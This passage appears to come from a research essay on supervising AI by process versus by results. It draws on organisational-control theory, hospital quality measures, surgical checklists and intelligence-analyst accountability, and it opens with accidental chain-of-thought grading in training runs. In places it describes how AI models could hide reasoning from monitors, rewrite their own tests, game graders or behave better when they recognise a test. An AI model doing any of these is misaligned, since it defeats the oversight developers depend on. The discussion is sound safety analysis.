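Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, criticized Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, and applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" where Anthropic had not. OpenAI later built software to scan its past training runs and found that some of its graders had also been reading the models' reasoning. According to Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader was used in 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic's mistake exposed the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for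 Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

These were accidents, unlike the false reports in Gujarat, and the harm was probably small. OpenAI found that the grader gave similar scores with and without the reasoning, and that monitors' measured ability to catch bad behaviour stayed fairly constant. Redwood's reviewer wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about the affected models.

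He also described how the remaining 20% might matter. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in one in every 1,000 affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those attempts. That would be about 15 attempts in every million across the whole run, too few to change a general score, but the model might still learn to stop mentioning the wish. OpenAI's staff told him they thought this unlikely but could not share their reasons.

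## When organizations supervise steps, and what professional standards achieve

Even a complete and honest record is useful only to a supervisor who can tell good work from bad by reading it. Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, argued that how an organization controls its members should depend on whether people know which steps lead to success and whether they can measure the results. Only some of the work AI systems do meets the conditions under which organizations do well by supervising steps.

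### Ouchi's four workplaces

Ouchi distinguished behaviour control (watching how people work) from output control (measuring what they produce). He described four workplaces that call for different controls.

- In a tin-can factory, engineers understand every stage of production. If the workers and machines do what they should, the manager knows that good cans are coming out without looking at one.
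- At a fashion boutique, nobody can write rules that would make a buyer successful. But the owner can measure each buyer's sales and profit margins, and how far the shop has to cut the price of the dresses left over.
- The Apollo moon programme met both conditions, since engineers could specify every step and everyone could see whether the capsule came back. Ouchi thought an organization in this position should use whichever control costs less. A single failure would have cost too much, so hundreds of ground controllers monitored each step.
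- A company's research laboratory meets neither condition. No set of rules leads to a discovery, and it may take fifty years for anyone to appreciate one.

Watching steps takes a lot of labour. Ouchi worked with a parts distributor where 22 people bought about 100,000 different items a year, while the warehouse needed about 1,400 people, including 150 managers. Part of the difference is that people have to move the goods. But the buyers also had less to find out, because they asked three or four manufacturers for a price and didn't have to judge how well each one ran its factory. The warehouse foremen spent their days watching people work. A developer who runs tests on a program instead of reading it saves effort in much the same way as the buyers.

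The Webb telescope, one of Ought's main examples, resembles Apollo in that everyone would soon learn whether it worked. Ought wanted to extend the same kind of trust to tasks whose results are unavailable, and some of those tasks are more like the work of a research laboratory.

### Where four AI tasks belong

The table gives Ouchi's recommended control for each combination of conditions, with his example and a comparable AI task.

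| | People know which steps lead to success | People don't know which steps lead to success |
|---|---|---|
| **People can measure the results** | Behaviour or output control. Ouchi's example: Apollo. AI task: competition mathematics | Output control. Ouchi's example: the boutique. AI task: writing code that has tests |
| **People can't measure the results** | Behaviour control. Ouchi's example: the tin-can factory. AI task: a literature review | Clan control, which relies on shared values. Ouchi's example: the research laboratory. AI task: thirty-year policy advice |

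Competition mathematics doesn't quite fit this category, because nobody has a recipe for solving a new problem the way engineers have one for making cans. But a reader can tell whether each step follows from the earlier ones, and a chain of valid steps guarantees a correct conclusion. A supervisor can therefore check a solution without knowing in advance how to reach it, which is possible in few other subjects.

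Programmers can read code as well as run it, but no approved way of writing a program guarantees that it will work, so testing the code is a more natural control than supervising how it is written. Tests work only while they measure the right thing. Once an AI system learns to rewrite its own tests, they no longer do, and the developer has to treat the task as if its results were unavailable.

A literature review suits behaviour control because researchers have learned which steps reduce errors, such as having two people screen each study separately. Ouchi suggested that an organization might write rules for 90% of events and leave the rest to a superior, which seems a sensible way to run an AI reviewer too. A review's conclusion is harder to check than its steps. Elicit compares its searches with the studies that Cochrane's reviewers included, but this compares one process with another and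 doesn't show whether the conclusion about a treatment is true.

For the last task, suppose a government asks an AI system whether to raise the pension age from 66 to 70 over thirty years. The ministers will have retired before the results arrive, and nobody will see what would have happened under the old pension age. Ought's approach would divide the question. A demographer can project how many people will reach 66 using a method other demographers understand, and an economist can check what happened to employment after earlier increases. But predicting whether voters will still accept the policy in 2050 meets neither of Ouchi's conditions. Dividing the task shrinks the part that nobody can supervise, but the final advice still depends on that part.

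### Relying on values when nobody can check the work

Ouchi expected a research laboratory to choose its members carefully, teach them shared values, and then rely on those values, an approach he called clan control. He did not think the laboratory should fall back on inspecting its scientists' steps. He warned that controls based on unreliable measurements would probably reward "a narrow range of maladaptive behavior".

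A laboratory hires scientists who have spent years learning to care about sound research. Ouchi thought that conferences, journal articles and seminars where colleagues give newcomers a hard time rewarded the right attitudes and reminded everyone what they should be trying to achieve, even if nobody could tell whether they were achieving it. These practices may look like empty ritual to an outsider.

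Ouchi's most striking example of a clan was the lending clubs of Chinese and Japanese immigrants in the United States. Members financed one another's new businesses without stating an interest rate. Because they knew a great deal about the borrowers, who belonged to the same network of families, they could make loans that no bank would risk. The clubs admitted members only by birthright, and he thought that clans coped badly with newcomers and with people who were too different from one another.

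Clan control also requires that members want almost the same things as the organization. Ouchi argued that an organization can employ people with quite different goals if it measures their performance precisely, and can manage while knowing little about how well they perform if their goals barely differ from its own, but that it needs at least one of these conditions.

Ouchi's framework poses a problem for advocates of process-based supervision. They worry that advanced AI systems may have goals of their own, and they recommend supervising steps partly for tasks whose results nobody can measure. If people also can't tell which steps are good, the framework offers no safe way to use a system whose goals they doubt. The developer would have to establish by some other means that the system's goals match people's, or not give it the task.

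Advocates can reply that supervisors often recognize unacceptable steps even when they can't recognize the best ones. At the parts distributor, the purchasing manager judged buyers largely by the prices they obtained, but also forbade them to accept gifts from suppliers. The manager didn't need to know how to buy parts well to set this rule. A supervisor of the pension adviser could likewise mark down an invented statistic or a hidden assumption without knowing what the pension age should be, which would make the advice more honest but not necessarily wiser.

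### Work that managers cannot see

In his 1989 book *Bureaucracy*, the American political scientist James Q. Wilson used a similar pair of questions to sort government agencies into four types. He asked whether managers can observe what their staff do, and whether they can observe what changes as a result. Tavich (2017), in *New Zealand Productivity Commission Internship*, applied Wilson's types to tasks at New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development.

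| Wilson's type | Can managers observe the work? | Can they observe the results? | Tavich's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Paying income support to older people |
| Procedural | Yes | No | Policy advice |
| Craft | No | Yes | Helping people into employment |
| Coping | No | No | Social work to protect people at risk |

The boundaries between Wilson's types are not sharp. Tavich notes that preventing fraud is part of paying income support, yet officials use more discretion in that work and managers find it harder to observe. Wilson advised readers to use the types with caution.

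Wilson asked whether a manager can see the work, while Ouchi asked whether anyone knows which work succeeds. The difference matters for AI because developers can log everything an agent does. A good log can let a supervisor observe what would be craft or coping work if a person did it, but it doesn't show which steps are good. Similarly, Tavich treats policy advice as procedural because a minister receives a document that anyone can read, but its readers may still not know whether the advice will work.

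Wilson thought that in procedural agencies, how people do the job tends to become more important than whether it succeeds. One of his examples was a peacetime army, where officers can inspect every detail of training and equipment but can't test any of it against a real enemy. An AI adviser would be in a similar position if it always got high marks for its method but its advice was never tested against results.

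Wilson (1993) returned to the issue in *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, an essay on the police. He observed that people who try to measure a police force's success usually measure its process instead, through response times, arrests and the share of crimes it clears up. These figures may have no connection with crime or public order. Crime rates are not much better measures, because so much besides policing affects them.

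Wilson's remedy was to measure smaller results closer to the work. A police force that wanted to make one street safer might pay a resident to count suspected drug dealers there at set times, before and after officers tried something new. Similarly, people supervising an AI pension adviser could ask it for forecasts about the first year and compare them with what happened. Bad forecasts would be a reason to distrust its thirty-year advice, though good ones wouldn't show that the advice was right.

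### Who appeals to professional standards

Advocates of process-based supervision rarely mention professional standards. Ought, Anthropic and Karnofsky based their original arguments on examples of telescopes, coaching and plans. Ought's literature review comes closest, since its preference for randomized trials with a low risk of bias is a standard of medical research. But Ought uses the review to show how to divide a task, not to argue from the success of the medical profession.

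Medical negligence law could support that argument. In a negligence case over a patient's death, an English court mainly asks whether a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did. Graders could judge an AI system's diagnosis by the same test. Patil and colleagues report a related argument from debates about health care, that clinicians can learn what to change from measures of process. Staff who see a high death rate know that something may be wrong at their hospital, but a record of late antibiotics also shows them where to start.

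Professions control their members in other ways too. Mintzberg (1980), in *Structure in 5's*, distinguished standardizing the work from standardizing skills. A rule that a nurse must confirm a patient's name before an operation standardizes the work and resembles process-based supervision. Medical school standardizes skills, so a hospital can let a surgeon decide how to operate. Ouchi added that doctors and nurses learn values during their long training, and that their certification was a sign of integrity as well as competence. He used the word "clan" only for a single organization, but he thought teaching shared values served a similar purpose in a profession.

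Anthropic appeals to professional conduct in its January 2026 constitution, which describes the character and behaviour it wants its Claude models to have. The constitution encourages Claude to ask what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, then adjust for the ways an AI system's position differs. Its examples of professional standards include doing careful work even if nobody will check it and being honest about mistakes. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules, though it adds a few absolute prohibitions.

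The advice to be careful when nobody is checking is closer to clan control than to process-based supervision, because it is useful only if the system has taken on the values behind it. A grader who scores each step doesn't need the system to care about good work. The two approaches overlap in training. Anthropic uses the constitution to create example conversations and to rank possible responses, and ranking responses by a standard of conduct is one way to supervise how a system behaves, though it differs from grading every step of a task against an accepted method.

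An AI developer lacks some of the safeguards of a human profession. A medical school observes its students for years, and a bad doctor has colleagues who trained elsewhere and may notice. All copies of a Claude model share the same weights, so, as the constitution acknowledges, their mistakes can repeat and compound. But a developer can put a model through thousands of staged temptations before releasing it, which no medical school could do with a student. These tests are less informative if the model recognizes them and behaves better than it would in actual use.

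### Hospitals that followed recommended treatment

Medicine offers some of the best evidence on whether following professional standards leads to good results. In 2004, most American hospitals began reporting how often they gave recommended treatments for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. The ten measures included giving heart-attack patients aspirin on arrival and giving pneumonia patients antibiotics promptly. Werner and Bradlow (2006), in *Relationship between Medicare's hospital compare performance measures and mortality rates*, compared the reports of 3,657 hospitals with their death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were.

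Hospitals three-quarters of the way up the rankings had about 5 fewer deaths per 1,000 heart-attack patients during the hospital stay, and 12 fewer within a year, than hospitals a quarter of the way up. The difference was 1 or 2 deaths per 1,000 patients for heart failure and 1 to 5 for pneumonia.

Another analysis of the same measures sounds more favourable, but its findings are similar. According to the Commonwealth Fund's *The Inverse Relationship Between Mortality Rates and Performance* (2007), Ashish Jha and his colleagues found that high-scoring hospitals had 7% to 15% lower odds of death for each condition. If 100 of every 1,000 patients would otherwise die, reducing the odds by 10% would mean about 91 deaths, or 9 fewer. That difference may be small for the purpose of ranking hospitals, but not for patients.

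Neither comparison shows that a hospital would save this many lives by raising its score. Well-run hospitals may give aspirin promptly and also have better nurses. Werner, Bradlow and Asch (2008), in *Hospital Performance Measures and Quality of Care*, estimated how much of the difference the measured treatments could explain, using the clinical trials that had shown each treatment to work. For most of the heart-attack measures, the difference in deaths between hospitals was three times as large as the trials predicted. If that ratio applied to the 12 deaths per 1,000, the treatments themselves would account for

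$$\frac{12}{3} = 4$$

and the other 8 would reflect things that good hospitals do but nobody measured.

A patient choosing a hospital benefits from all 12, whatever their cause, but a hospital that improves only the treatments on the list can expect about 4. The same difference applies to step scores in AI. Developers who use them to choose between finished solutions benefit from everything that goes with a high score, while training on them may improve only what the graders score. This may partly explain why DeepSeek found step graders good at ranking solutions but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training.

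### Surgical checklists

A surgical checklist is closer to step-by-step supervision than a hospital ranking is, because it tells a team what to do during each operation. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges before the patient leaves the operating room. In 2009, Alex Haynes and his colleagues reported strong results from introducing it in eight hospitals around the world, which led the United Kingdom's health service to begin a national programme within weeks.

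A much larger test came later in Ontario. The provincial government announced that hospitals would have to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist, and nearly all adopted one between 2008 and 2010. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after adoption.

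| | Before the checklist | After the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Complications, eight hospitals | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Deaths, eight hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Complications, Ontario | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| Deaths, Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The data on deaths are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds to a 3% increase, so the checklist may have saved some lives there, but the near-halving that Haynes and his colleagues had seen is well outside that range.

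Ontario's surgical teams may not have used the checklist properly. The province's hospitals reported using one in at least 98% of operations from the summer of 2010, but *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, in The Hospitalist, reports that Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted such figures. At a Dutch hospital where the checklist was compulsory, staff completed every item in only 39% of operations. Patients with fully completed checklists had far lower odds of dying than patients treated before the checklist was introduced, while those with partly completed checklists did no better than the earlier patients. Urbach and colleagues caution that much of this gap probably reflects which patients got a full checklist. A team may skip items when rushing to save a patient who was already more likely to die.

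The original results may also have overstated the checklist's benefits. Staff in the eight hospitals knew researchers were studying them, and people often work more carefully when watched. Most other studies that found large benefits combined the checklist with extensive team training or a wider set of safety measures, neither of which Ontario required. People who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada objected to the methods of Urbach's study in an article published by Longwoods, and worried that the study would harm patients.

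Later evidence is still mixed. In 2015, Arvid Haugen and his colleagues published a trial that introduced the checklist to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the overall fall in deaths was not statistically significant. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found that the checklist did not consistently reduce adverse events after surgery.

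The checklist probably helps when teams use it as its designers intended, but requiring hospitals to report its use does not ensure that teams use it this way. High reported compliance could mean that staff ticked boxes without doing the checks (decoupling), or that they did the checks and gained little. AI developers can rule out skipped steps by having software run each one, but they would still need to look at results to find out whether the steps do any good.

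### Judging intelligence analysts

Good results are hard even to define in intelligence analysis. American intelligence agencies failed to foresee the attacks of September 2001 and wrongly reported that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A 2007 directive then set eight standards for their analysts. Seven concern method or presentation, such as describing how reliable the sources are, separating evidence from assumptions and considering alternative explanations. The eighth requires judgements to be as accurate as the available information allows.

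Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a 2011 chapter for the American National Academies, took the case for this emphasis on process seriously. They listed several ways in which scoring accuracy can mislead:

- A good warning may look wrong because a government acted on it and prevented the event.
- A deadline can be arbitrary. An analyst who said in 1988 that the Soviet Union would probably last five more years but not ten was wrong about the five years, yet closer to the truth than most experts.
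- An analyst may exaggerate a threat on purpose because missing it would be much worse than a false alarm.

People can also manipulate accuracy scores, for instance by answering more easy questions. At the food company H. J. Heinz, managers who earned bonuses for increasing profits each year changed the timing of shipments to make growth look steady, at a cost to the company.

But Tetlock and Mellers thought rough measures of accuracy were far better than none. Analysts who answer only for their methods may put their effort into looking rigorous, and reviewers who share their outlook may miss the same mistakes the analysts do. Without accuracy scores, an agency can't tell whether a reform has improved its analysts' judgement or only made them quicker to raise the alarm.

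Suppose analysts assess 100 countries, of which 10 are secretly building nuclear weapons. The numbers below are invented.

| | Weapons programmes detected | Other countries wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious analysts | 5 of 10 | 5 of 90 |
| The same analysts after a scandal about a missed programme | 9 of 10 | 34 of 90 |

Under the standard statistical model of such judgements, the analysts detect four more programmes only because they require less evidence before accusing a country. They are no better at telling the two groups of countries apart, so the agency would be mistaken to celebrate. A developer could make the same mistake with an AI system that reviews code. If graders penalize it for every bug it misses, it may learn to flag more lines without understanding the code any better, and nobody will know unless someone counts the false alarms.

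One argument for judging analysts by process is that an analyst who makes only 20 forecasts a year may do well or badly by luck, so it seems unfair to judge her on the results. This argument is weaker for AI, which can be tested on many more forecasts. If one analyst is right 70% of the time in the long run and another 75%, chance will typically shift the gap between their scores by about 14 percentage points over 20 independent forecasts, much more than the real difference of 5 points. Over 10,000 forecasts, the typical shift is less than 1 point. A developer can ask an AI system that many questions in a day if the answers are already available and the system hasn't seen them.

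Tetlock and Mellers wanted agencies to run competitions between different methods and to test mixtures of process and outcome accountability. Some banks already combine the two. Their traders earn more for higher profits but can lose their jobs for breaking risk limits, even when doing so is very profitable. In the forecasting tournament that began three years later, forecasters under mixed accountability were almost as accurate as those under pure outcome accountability. The banks' rule suggests a different mixture for AI, in which results earn a reward only if every step stays within set limits.

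### How results correct a standard

Professional standards stay useful partly because people revise them when results are bad. One of the ten measures in the hospital study was whether doctors gave heart-attack patients a beta blocker, which slows the heart, soon after arrival. Earlier trials had supported this practice. In 2005, researchers published COMMIT, a trial of nearly 46,000 patients in China. For every 1,000 people who received the drug early, about five fewer had another heart attack and five fewer developed a dangerous heart rhythm, but eleven more went into shock because their hearts could not pump enough blood. Medicare, the American public insurance programme that published the scores, dropped the measure in 2009.

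An inspector who checked whether doctors followed the standard could not have discovered this, because the doctors who followed it most closely were the ones giving the drug. Someone outside the inspection had to count what happened to patients. Ouchi's tin-can manager also depends on results, since he can trust the process without checking the cans only because someone has already checked many earlier ones.

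Developers who supervise an AI system's steps need a similar source of correction. The SkillCoach researchers already check revised rubrics against results, and developers could do the same while keeping results out of the system's reward. This brings back some pressure from outcomes, but much less than training on them directly. Suppose a developer writes eight versions of a grading standard, tries each one, and keeps the version whose approved answers turn out best. The results have then decided only which of eight versions to use, which amounts to

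$$\log_2 8 = 3$$

yes-or-no decisions. Training on outcomes might use 100,000 such verdicts, one for each attempt, and so give a system far more opportunity to learn a trick. The protection weakens if the developer repeats the comparison hundreds of times.

Medicine also has the advantage that heart attacks are common and patients recover or die within weeks, which will be hard to reproduce for some AI tasks. A standard for literature reviews can get similar feedback if researchers later run large trials on the same questions. For thirty-year policy advice, developers could train a model only on text from before 1990, ask it about the pension reforms of that time, and see which grading standard favoured the advice that looks best now. But few countries made comparable reforms, and people still disagree about what would have happened without them. A grading standard for such advice could be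 as mistaken as the one for early beta blockers and remain in use for decades before anyone had the evidence to change it.
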